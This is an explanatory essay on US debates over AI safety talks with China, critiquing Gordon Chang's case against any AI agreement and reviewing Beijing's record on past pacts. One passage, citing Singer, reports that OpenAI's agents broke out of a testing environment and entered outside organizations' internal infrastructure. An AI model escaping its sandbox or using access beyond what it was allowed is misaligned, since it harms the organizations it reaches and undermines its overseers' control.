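# US China Hawks and AI: Whether to Talk to Beijing About Safety, and Whether China Is the Main Competitor

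## What the dispute is about

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, and Americans disagree about how to deal with Beijing over it. Part of the disagreement is about AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Some of that harm could cross borders. Shortly before the two countries' presidents met in September 2026, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) listed the dangers on which people hoped for a new consensus: non-state groups making biological weapons, hackers crippling national infrastructure, and AI models going rogue. The rest is about power. Many people in Washington expect the country with the better AI to end up with the stronger economy and military, and they distrust any dealings with Beijing that might narrow the American lead.

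### Who the China hawks are

A China hawk holds that China's government is a hostile rival, and that the United States should respond with pressure and strength more than accommodation. The term comes from "war hawk," a person who prefers fighting to diplomacy, but a China hawk need not want a war. On AI, the hawks mostly want to keep things from China, especially advanced chips. An earlier, loose group of politicians and journalists also saw China as a major security threat. William Triplett, a former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, named it the "Blue Team," after the color of the American side in war games. Most of the group were conservatives, though they had allies among pro-labor Democrats on some issues.

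In the AI debate, the label covers Gordon Chang, a senior fellow at the Gatestone Institute, and Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, plainly belong too, having written *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is a less obvious case. He led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, so the label does not follow party lines. In Congress, the main hawkish forum is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. At an April hearing, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator compared supplying China with cutting-edge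 chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race."

The label "hawk" fits arguments better than institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations takes no policy positions, and it has published both McGuire's essay and a podcast episode called *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Hawks also disagree about talking to Beijing. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, accepts limited cooperation with China where it advances US interests without reducing US security. Yusuf Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, urged the House committee to set up a task force against Chinese copying of American models. Another of the institute's contributors, Salvador (2026), applauded Donald Trump in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* for discussing AI "guardrails" with Xi Jinping.

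### Chips, copying and mutual blame

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power for training and running AI models, and compute comes from advanced chips. Much of the argument is therefore about export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale to China of these chips and the machines that make them. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Chang (2026) notes in *Do Not Let China Cow Us on AI* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had to limit subscriptions to its popular Kimi K3 model in July because it lacked compute. Chang complains that Washington is now relieving the shortage, since the Trump administration has issued export permits and Chinese companies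 have reportedly ordered $35 billion worth of Nvidia's "semi-advanced" chips.

A developer short of compute can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials treat Chinese companies' distillation of American models as a kind of theft. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. All of this bears on the capability gap, the number of months by which Chinese models trail the best American ones on some stated measure. McGuire estimates the gap at eight months.

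Each government looks at these facts and blames the other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the week before the September summit, says that the United States accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and that China accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry." Trump argued that regulating AI could let China overtake America. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds, China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook."

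The Chinese suspicion extends to safety talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, that such talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise. American hawks suspect nearly the reverse, that Beijing wants the talks in order to catch up. Either fear can keep people away from a meeting, even though they can't both be right about what it would achieve.

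### Two questions that people run together

The dispute is over whether the United States should engage Beijing on AI safety and whether it should treat China as its primary AI competitor. Engagement here means any deliberate contact with Beijing on AI risk, from a meeting of experts to a binding agreement. The two questions are separate, though it is easy to assume that anyone who sees China as the main competitor must oppose talks.

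Amodei's essay is a counterexample. According to the Associated Press report, Amodei wants the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the restrictions on chips, and also thinks that "global pacing will require cooperation with China." These aims don't contradict each other, though Beijing may refuse to cooperate with someone who is trying to hold it back, and the reaction of the *Global Times* is some evidence that it would. Mark Beall, who starts from a more hawkish position, combined the two aims in a similar way in Townhall during the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Xi had asked for the two countries to be "partners, not rivals." Beall called that a false dilemma and proposed continued competition, with guardrails on a narrow set of risks that includes weaponization and runaway AI.

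People combine their answers to the two questions in other ways too. Chang treats China as the rival and rejects any agreement. Thorbecke wants safety talks and suspects that American AI companies feel the most competitive pressure from one another, whatever they say about China.

The dispute over engagement is about both feasibility and desirability. The feasibility question is whether Beijing would agree to anything worthwhile and then comply. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, apparently thinks an agreement is achievable, saying in September 2026, "This is like a one-page document." McGuire thinks an effective agreement is unattainable so long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. The desirability question is whether the United States would gain even if Beijing did comply. A person could accept that Beijing would honor a limit on military AI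 and still oppose the limit because American forces would give up more.

Much of the disagreement over whether talks with Beijing are desirable is about what kind of danger AI poses. Yang (2026) compares two kinds in the title *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. A pathogen threatens both countries wherever it gets loose, so each gains when the other handles it carefully. With missiles, what makes one country safer can leave the other weaker. Frontier AI arguably resembles both, since the same model might help a terrorist make a weapon and help an army win a war, which is one reason neither side of the argument can simply dismiss the other.

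Feasibility matters more when an arrangement puts more at stake. If Beijing secretly broke a limit on AI development, the United States could be worse off than with no limit, because only the Americans would have stopped. The United States would lose very little if Beijing failed to answer an emergency line. Whether China can be trusted is therefore too broad a question to settle whether to engage.

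### A ladder of engagement

The least demanding kind of contact is a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts who do not officially represent their governments talk to each other. In a "Track 1.5" dialogue, officials also attend in a private capacity. Thorbecke counts a dozen such discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* gives the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists, as an example. Kelly's *Ahead of Beijing* describes meetings in Shanghai and Beijing at which an American institute tried out ideas about loss of control over AI. Such meetings require hardly any trust because participants disclose only what they choose to and cannot commit their governments to anything, but for the same reasons they settle little.

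Official dialogue between governments requires at least that each side believe the other has come to discuss the same subject. That condition was not met at the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls. In official dialogue, governments mainly have to disclose what they fear and, in broad terms, what they are doing about it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi need only "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries."

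The two governments agreed in September 2026 on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Such a channel requires more candor, because a government using it has to admit that something has gone wrong, perhaps at one of its own companies and before anyone knows the cause. The other government also has to believe the message. But neither has to show the other how its models work or stop building them. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, gives a concrete reason for wanting a channel. OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a testing environment and got into the internal infrastructure of outside organizations, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. If the accidental victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted an explanation quickly.

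Sharing testing methods would begin to reveal the technology itself, because evaluators on both sides would compare how they check models for dangerous abilities. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) suggests discussing how to organize "red teams," groups who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, while withholding the specific prompts they use and any specialized biological knowledge. Each side would have to trust the other not to use what it learns about safety to build a more capable or more dangerous model. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points to a rough Cold War precedent, American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It is harder to say whether AI testing can be separated from AI capability as cleanly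 as a lock can be separated from a warhead.

Verified limits on development are at the top. These are promises not to build or release certain systems, together with verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that this step need not require the most trust, because inspection can take the place of trust, and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would have to let the other see enough to be confident that it has held back. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* doubts that this is possible, because an AI program that obeys a treaty looks just like one that violates it.

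Some promises don't fit neatly on this ladder. In 2024 the two governments declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Both promises limit conduct and were reached through official dialogue, without verification. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen agreement will work. Such a promise requires little disclosure but relies heavily on trust, or on each side having its own reasons to keep it.

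### Where people stand

Chang rejects any AI agreement with Beijing and told Fox News in late 2023 that a deal would be "unenforceable." de la Bruyère and Picarsic (2024) warn Washington against extending "a cooperative hand to the bad guy." They question both the feasibility and the desirability of a deal. Picarsic told Fox News that China had proved an unreliable partner and that the United States would get nothing from a deal.

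McGuire would have Washington talk to Beijing while putting pressure on it. The talks would cover only AI safety and exclude export controls, which Washington would tighten to widen the US lead in AI. McGuire does not expect an agreement soon but hopes to create the conditions for one later.

Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants narrow cooperation on extreme risks, crisis management and verification tools, but rejects a grand bargain or any trade of chips for safety promises. Singer approvingly quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who calls sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity." The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes a related case, in which the United States need not trust China, share its frontier models or slow down.

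Dividing people into supporters and opponents of "engagement" hides most of their differences over what agreements to seek. McGuire, the hawk, is in one respect the more ambitious of the two Americans. He wants maximum pressure to lead eventually to an agreement that constrains AI development, whereas Singer would begin with smaller measures and build up. A Brookings commentary supports dialogue on reducing risk but objects to McGuire's goal, roughly because it is too ambitious. R Street welcomes dialogue and crisis channels but opposes Washington signing anything binding.

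Others question whether there is a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to win policies it wanted, including looser regulation and military partnerships, and that the story may rest on misconceptions. A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) calls the race partly an after-the-fact "rationalization of policy" in the United States but sees a real political and economic imperative for China to race. If that speaker is right, American policymakers could be mistaken about their own motives and still face a competitor that is racing.

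## Gordon Chang's argument against any AI agreement

Gordon Chang trained as a lawyer at Cornell and is one of the most familiar critics of China on American television. When The Jewish Press (2021) asked whether China threatened the United States, Chang answered that it was a danger to every country. He is still best known for *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001). His later books include *The Great U.S.-China Tech War* and *Plan Red*.

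In that book Chang forecast that the Communist Party would lose power within about ten years. At the end of 2011 he admitted in *Foreign Policy* that he had got the date wrong, and moved the collapse to 2012. The party still governs, but Chang continues to expect decline. In *Gordon Chang Breaks Down Trump-Xi Summit and What's Next* (Jekielek, 2026), an Epoch Times interview conducted shortly after the May summit in Beijing, he called China "a rapidly failing society" and thought that within a couple of years it would be unable to hide its economic trouble even with propaganda.

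Chang's forecasting record is a fair reason to discount his claims about how weak China is and where it is heading. It has almost no bearing on whether anyone could enforce an AI agreement, which depends on what inspectors can learn from software and what governments would let them see. But Chang also relies on claims about what Beijing wants and how badly it needs help, and his record makes those claims somewhat less credible.

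### The 2023 essay

Chang set out the argument most fully in "China's AI Trap," an essay for the Gatestone Institute. He almost certainly wrote it in late 2023, since he gives no year when quoting a remark that Joe Biden made on "November 16," the day after meeting Xi Jinping in California. Biden had just announced that American and Chinese experts would discuss the risks of AI. One likely subject was nuclear command and control, the systems and procedures leaders use to order a launch.

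Chang was answering two people who had spoken to the trade publication Breaking Defense for *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that Washington should welcome China's interest in rules for AI. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staffer now at the Special Competitive Studies Project, said that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Chang replied that America should not want an AI agreement with China on that subject "or any other matter." His reasoning comes to roughly this:

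1. Machines should not control the launch of nuclear weapons.
2. Nobody could enforce an agreement saying so. Neither China, Russia nor the United States would let foreigners read millions of lines of its code, or station themselves at its facilities to vet each update.
3. China breaks pacts that nobody can enforce. Chang's example is the Biological Weapons Convention.
4. Beijing wants to talk about AI largely because it trails the United States and thinks an agreement would help it catch up.
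5. Beijing would want something in return, most likely easier access to advanced chips.
6. Washington, for its part, might give up the advantages that AI offers in targeting conventional munitions.

Chang concludes that the United States should refuse any AI agreement with China. Rebutting his claims about code and broken pacts would address only whether an agreement would hold. He would still have his claims about catching up, chips and munitions as reasons to refuse one.

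Chang also claims more generally that whatever China wants is "almost certainly not in the interest" of the United States or anyone else. If true, this would make the rest of his argument unnecessary, but it is surely too strong. Beijing presumably wants to avoid destruction caused by a faulty sensor, and Washington has good reason to want the same.

### What Chang takes from the Petrov incident

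Chang's best example of a shared danger comes from the Cold War. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet early-warning center south of Moscow, when alarms indicated that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles from Montana. More than thirty reliability checks seemed to confirm the attack. Petrov decided that the alarms were false, a decision he later attributed to "a funny feeling in my gut." He was right. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds for missiles.

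Chang writes that Soviet procedures required a retaliatory launch, and that a machine in Petrov's place would have carried it out. This slightly simplifies the story, because Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, who would then have decided what to do. Still, if he had reported five incoming missiles, they would have been frightened and had only minutes to think, and Chang is right that there is no obvious reason a system built to act on its sensors would have rejected the alarm.

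In the 2023 essay, Chang says that algorithms cannot include gut feelings. Two years later, in the Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, he allows that a machine may one day form them. The Petrov example doesn't really depend on whether machines can have gut feelings, because Petrov also had a reason to distrust the alarm. By his own later account, he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Perhaps a good enough AI system could reason the same way, but a government would still be risking its existence on the system doing so in a situation nobody had planned for.

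Chang uses the incident only to establish that humans should stay in charge. He then says that something can be "absolutely necessary" and still not be worth an agreement. But if the Soviet Union had fired because of the false alarm, the United States would have fired back and destroyed it. Moscow therefore had its own reason to keep a human in charge, whether or not Washington did the same and whether or not anyone was checking. This makes nuclear launch an awkward first example for a case against all AI agreements.

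### Can a pledge hold without inspection?

"Unenforceable" can mean that a government cannot detect the other side's cheating, or that it cannot do anything about the cheating it detects. Chang's point about code is about detection, and it is a strong one. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both the United States and China as opaque about AI's role in their nuclear command systems. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, favors talks but makes a similar concession in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He writes that outsiders can detect the signatures of missiles and warheads, but that algorithms are much harder to count, let alone understand.

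But a promise that nobody can check may still be one that nobody wants to break. Suppose a government is thinking of secretly letting a machine decide when to launch. It would gain some military advantage, *G*. It would also add some probability, *p*, of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and would suffer a loss, *L*, if that happened. Leaving aside the chance of getting caught, it has a reason to cheat only if

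*G* > *p* × *L*.

This comparison does not depend on inspections. *L* is close to everything the government has, so even a small *p* can outweigh a considerable *G*. Chang should not think that *p* is tiny, because he believes that an automated system would have failed the test that Petrov passed. A Chinese leader who agreed with Chang about Petrov would keep the pledge out of self-interest.

A Chinese leader may disagree with Chang about Petrov, or may think that *G* is very large. In the Pacific Research Institute essay, Chang argues that automation would make China's arsenal more fearsome. An enemy would gain nothing by killing China's leaders in a surprise attack if the missiles would then launch on their own. The Soviet Union built such a system, called "Dead Hand" or "Perimeter," which, according to The Washington Times (2024), can launch long-range missiles automatically if the country's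 leaders are dead or incapacitated, and reportedly remains in use. So at least one nuclear power seems to have decided that some automation was worth the risk.

This is a better argument than anything in the 2023 essay, but it is an odd reason to expect secret cheating. A dead hand deters only an enemy who knows about it, or at least suspects it exists. If China automated its missiles and told no one, it would take on the risk of an accident without deterring anyone. If it let Washington know, the United States would not need to inspect any code to discover the breach. This reply isn't conclusive, because Beijing could get some deterrence by hinting at such a system while denying it. Chang also says that AI could improve a Chinese first strike. Perhaps it could, but using AI to plan the attack wouldn't violate a pledge that humans will make the launch decision.

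A more troublesome objection is that spending a year negotiating the pledge may be pointless if each government would keep a human in charge anyway. One answer is that the incentives can change. If Beijing came to believe that American machines could fire within seconds, it might feel that it had to match their speed, and *G* would go up. A public promise might calm that fear slightly, though an unverified one can't calm it much. It also gives officials in both countries something to cite when a general or a contractor proposes taking the human out. These benefits are modest, and their worth depends on what Washington has to give up for them.

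The nuclear pledge required Washington to give up almost nothing. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that the United States had already committed, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. If China broke the pledge, Americans would face an automated Chinese arsenal, but they might face one without a pledge too. The pledge could leave them worse off only by making them complacent, and it is hard to believe that American intelligence agencies would stop watching China's missile forces because of a joint statement.

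So Chang's sixth premise, about giving up military advantages, is false for this agreement. He defends it by switching from nuclear launch to conventional targeting. The worry had some basis at the time, because a few days before the 2023 summit the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in nuclear command. No such ban followed, and the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense had doubted that either government would accept a binding restriction.

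Chang and Wang are closer here than Chang's quotation suggests. Wang told the same reporter that American and Chinese interests could align on nuclear weapons, but that with conventional weapons "it gets a little murkier." Comparing the gains and losses helps explain why. A mistake by an autonomous drone might kill a dozen people or sink a ship, which is terrible but would not end the country that sent it, while reacting faster than the enemy could decide a battle. Because *L* is much smaller and *G* possibly larger, each side has a motive to cheat and fears that the other is cheating, so an agreement without inspection probably does favor the less scrupulous party.

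Definitions would also be a problem. Breaking Defense notes that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. That would exclude the great majority of systems a military might want to build. China could support a ban under that definition and keep nearly all its systems, while American lawyers argued over whether the United States had to give up more.

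Chang's objection is therefore strongest against agreements in which a secret cheater would gain something valuable, such as limits on conventional weapons or frontier model development. He was wrong to extend it to every AI agreement, and especially to choose as his main example the one in which a cheater has so little to gain.

### What Beijing wants

The rest of Chang's argument is about China's motives. In 2023 he took China's willingness to talk as a sign of a trap to get American chips. In May 2024, Chinese officials at the Geneva talks turned down American proposals on AI and nuclear launch. In the Pacific Research Institute essay, Chang calls this a "quick and adamant rejection" and infers that China probably means to automate its nuclear forces. He treats both willingness and refusal as evidence of bad intent, so it is a little hard to see what Beijing could have done that he would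 have counted in its favor.

A defender of Chang could reconcile the two by supposing that Beijing did want chips, and lost interest when it found that the Americans were offering only a promise about missiles. That would fit his fifth premise, and the Chinese delegation did want to talk about export controls in Geneva. But there are less sinister explanations for the refusal. Lawfare suggests that the American offer may have looked worthless to Beijing because Washington was conceding nothing new, and mentions "reactive devaluation," the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Other countries hesitated too. The United States had dropped similar wording from its own declaration on military AI, signed by dozens of countries, because some of them were not ready to endorse it.

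Beijing changed its answer in November 2024, when Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chang does not mention this in the Pacific Research Institute essay, written a year later, or in the interview with Jekielek, where he says that China "blew us off" and that talks are therefore clearly fruitless. The omission is serious because the statement is very nearly the agreement he had warned against. Sullivan describes more than a year of negotiation, slowed by Chinese suspicion of American proposals and by Russia's opposition to similar language. He mentions no concession on chips.

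The episode shows that Beijing will sometimes agree to something on AI without the concessions Chang expected it to demand. It doesn't prove that China is keeping its word, and Chang could fairly say that two leaders agreeing on a sentence is no evidence about what is in their computers. The episode supports Wang's view more than Chang's, though the agreement was harder to reach than Wang had suggested. He had called a nuclear pledge "the lowest-hanging fruit," but Sullivan, who spent a year pursuing one, writes that there is no such thing with the Chinese government.

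### Does China still trail?

Chang's fourth premise is that Beijing wants talks because it is behind, but he has come to describe the gap as smaller. Tech Diplomacy's *The Cold With China Over AI Dominance Is Already Here* (2024) reproduces the opening of a Newsweek column in which he described China as trailing and in need of help. By May 12, 2026, shortly before Trump reached Beijing, he was telling NewsNation that America's leads were "not enormous" and that "the Chinese are very close behind us." Both quotations come from Political Bytes' *AI Policy Would Be 'Impossible to Enforce Against China,' Gordon Chang Says* (2026), an AI-written news summary.

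These remarks don't contradict each other, because a country that is close behind is still behind and might still want the leader to slow down. But the change makes China's position weaker evidence of its motives. A country that is close behind and gaining has less need of a deal to catch up than one that is far behind and stuck, and may even fear that an agreement would keep it in second place. Beijing could then want talks for other reasons, including its stated one, that AI is dangerous.

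The premise holds up best on hardware. Fox News' *US vs China AI race* summarizes an August 2026 appearance in which Chang named capital and computing power as the main American advantages. If China is close on models but not on chips, then chips are what Beijing would most want from a negotiation. That is a good reason to exclude chips from the talks, as both McGuire and Singer propose, but not a reason to refuse to talk. Chang himself complains that the Trump administration has been issuing export permits for Nvidia chips, so China has been able to get some of what he feared it would demand without signing an AI agreement.

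### Racing ahead as the alternative

Chang thinks AI is dangerous. In 2023 he told Raasch and Sahakian, in *AI's threat to humanity will be far greater if China masters it* (2023), that it posed "a direct threat to humanity," and a greater one if China mastered it first. Three years later, just after Senator Bernie Sanders held an event with American and Chinese scientists on the need for cooperation, Chang told Jekielek that he agreed with Sanders that the technology was "incredibly dangerous." But he disagreed with Sanders about the remedy, saying that "what is necessary is not possible" and that policing an AI agreement is "not like counting warheads."

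Chang put it more mildly on NewsNation. He said cooperation with China and everyone else "sounds like a good thing," but in practice "it's not going to work," so American companies should "race ahead." He argues that if the United States dominates AI, other countries will adopt the standards of a free society rather than China's. He told Jekielek that this was "our only hope."

This argument has some merit. Countries that buy American AI systems will probably adopt some American rules too, and most people in democracies would prefer those to rules written by the Chinese Communist Party. A safety standard that a dozen governments follow may also do more good than a treaty that the United States and China sign but ignore.

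It is much less clear how winning would deal with the danger from China itself. Chang objects that Americans could not see inside Chinese systems to check that they complied with an agreement. They would have the same problem with an American standard, which Beijing would not even have promised to follow. If the Chinese are very close behind, a dangerous Chinese system would arrive soon after the American one, whoever had won. A dominant America might be better able to defend itself, as Chang could answer, but its lead in AI would not stop a faulty Chinese warning system from mistaking sunlight for missiles.

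Racing ahead also doesn't rule out talking. Even the hawks disagreed about the May summit. Michael Pillsbury of the Heritage Foundation called it "a stunning victory," as Chang reports in *Trump and Xi* (2026). When Jekielek observed that talk of AI cooperation had died away after the meeting, Chang said, "thank God for that." His relief was premature, because in September the two leaders agreed on a direct line for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American companies can keep racing whether or not Beijing ever uses that line.

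## Whether Beijing has kept past agreements

Chang argues that China breaks pacts nobody can enforce, but mentions only the Biological Weapons Convention. De la Bruyère and Picarsic give more examples in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), written after the Biden administration had hinted at cooperating with China on AI safety. They concede that the case for working with Beijing on shared problems is "compelling" in principle, but say Beijing has consistently exploited such cooperation. With AI, they expect China to trade a show of concern about safety for easier access to American technology and data. They also expect it to sign agreements that hold American companies back, break them "probably flagrantly," and then demand further concessions for complying in future.

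This prediction is based on Beijing's track record, so its reliability depends on how accurate that record is and how closely the past agreements resemble one on AI.

### The examples in the essay

In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear power program around the AP1000, a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. De la Bruyère and Picarsic write that over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. In 2014 American prosecutors accused a Chinese military officer of stealing Westinghouse's pipe specifications in 2010, while the company was building AP1000 plants in China.

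The Westinghouse case is good evidence that a Chinese partner may steal from the company it works with. It is weaker evidence that Beijing breaks agreements, because in 2010 Beijing had not yet promised Washington anything about commercial hacking. Westinghouse had also agreed to transfer some of its technology, so the competitor relies partly on knowledge that China paid for. The case is a strong reason to keep the inner workings of American AI models out of any joint safety project, but hardly a reason to refuse to talk to Beijing.

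China's record on North Korea sanctions is a better example of a broken promise. China voted for the UN Security Council sanctions and has insisted since 2006 that it obeys them. The G7, the European Union and three other countries nevertheless asked China to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach North Korea, apparently without result. Strict enforcement would be against Beijing's interests because it does not want North Korea to collapse, and China can veto any penalty the Security Council might consider.

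The essay's public health example combines separate complaints. De la Bruyère and Picarsic write that COVID-19 "likely emerged from a Chinese lab" that American money had helped to fund. If so, it was a catastrophic accident, but the accident itself did not benefit Beijing or break a promise. Their stronger complaint is that China then withheld critical information while stockpiling protective equipment. The International Health Regulations require governments, including China's, to report possible international health emergencies promptly and to keep sharing what they know. In 2015 the United States and China also agreed to speed up the full implementation of those rules, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's state visit. Of the essay's four examples, this one should most worry supporters of an AI incident channel, because the channel would depend on the same candor.

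On climate, the essay contrasts China's "endless COP pledges," made at the annual UN conferences, with its record construction of coal plants. But the Paris Agreement lets each government set its own target, and China's main one was for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak before 2030. That target was weak enough that China could build many coal plants by 2024 without breaking it. Xi's 2021 promise to "strictly control" coal power fits badly with the construction boom, but it was also weak, and hard to violate, because it included no number.

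Trade offers a clearer case of Beijing failing to keep its agreements. In the "Phase One" deal of 2020, China pledged to buy an additional $200 billion of American exports over two years. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, lists this among the commitments that China failed to meet, though the pandemic partly excuses the failure. China has also made repeated promises about technology transfer, the practice of making foreign companies hand over know-how in return for access to the Chinese market. The US Trade Representative's office found in 2018 that China had committed to eliminate aspects of this practice at least eight times since 2010, according to a text reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. Since China kept making much the same promise, it presumably had not kept the earlier ones.

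### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The most informative precedent is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi reached on September 25, 2015, because a private company was counting Chinese break-ins before and after it. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give its companies a competitive advantage. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to cooperate in investigating attacks from their own territory. Senior officials would meet by the end of the year, and twice a year after that, to review how well each side was responding to requests. They would also set up a hotline for disputes that escalated. The text does not provide for inspections or penalties.

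The wording left large loopholes. It still permitted spying for national security, so a government could say that it had stolen a design for its military. It could also say that it had not "knowingly" supported the contractor who stole it. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* notes that China appeared to accept, for the first time, the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. Only days earlier, in Seattle, Xi had seemed to treat the two as equivalent. The promise required little of Washington because, according to the Obama administration (2015), the US government did not spy for profit anyway.

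Beijing made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, its first such charges against foreign government personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and by late summer newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. On September 16, nine days before the agreement, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" and warned of countermeasures.

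Chinese hacking did fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the American cybersecurity company suspected of operating from China or supporting its interests. It counted 262 intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected American networks and 80 affected networks in other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye's chart shows the intrusions active in each month, so a long one presumably counts several times. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 percent in two years and reported that some security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

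The decline in Chinese hacking began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their agreement, so it is hard to credit the agreement for it. FireEye offered three other explanations. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves. A series of public reports in 2013 had exposed Chinese operations, including one by FireEye's Mandiant division that blamed a specific army unit. The American government had also begun to punish people for hacking. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, emphasized the embarrassment of 2013 and the indictments of 2014, according to NDTV, which also reports that the steepest drop came in the summer just before the summit. FireEye's analysts thought that Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

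The hackers may also have become harder to catch. FireEye could detect only activity visible through its customers and sensors, and its analysts described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused." After a public report exposed one group's favorite tool, the group switched to replacements with features for avoiding detection. Better concealment could explain some of the 90 percent fall, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

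Intrusions began to fall soon after the indictments and fell fastest as sanctions approached, which makes the threat of punishment a plausible cause. The timing also fits Xi's reorganization of the military, and FireEye's figures are not enough to separate their effects.

The hacking also continued. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. In the months up to March 2016, another group collected files on navigation software from inside an American technology company's network. Such software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye's analysts admitted that they often could not classify such thefts without knowing who ended up with the data. It is therefore unclear whether even this case violated the agreement.

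By 2018 the American government was less forgiving. In March the Trade Representative's office published a 215-page report on Chinese trade practices. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* treated the report as an official finding of violation, but noted that it gave no specifics about the incidents after 2015. The State Department was more cautious, and in July would say only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment, according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. In November, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*, the trade office said that the theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since its March report. The trade office had a motive to find violations, because it was building a case for tariffs. But in December the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to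 China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology companies, and it is hard to believe that the agreement was still having much effect.

A hawk can fairly say that Beijing kept the promise for about three years at best, and that indictments probably did more than the signature. A supporter of engagement can answer that the United States gave up practically nothing for an agreement that greatly reduced theft, or at least contributed to the reduction. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, adds that the summit laid the foundation for an international rule against such theft, and G20 leaders did endorse a similar rule two months later. The evidence is compatible with both sides' claims, but it doesn't support the view that Beijing never changes its behavior, or the view that a signed promise alone will change it.

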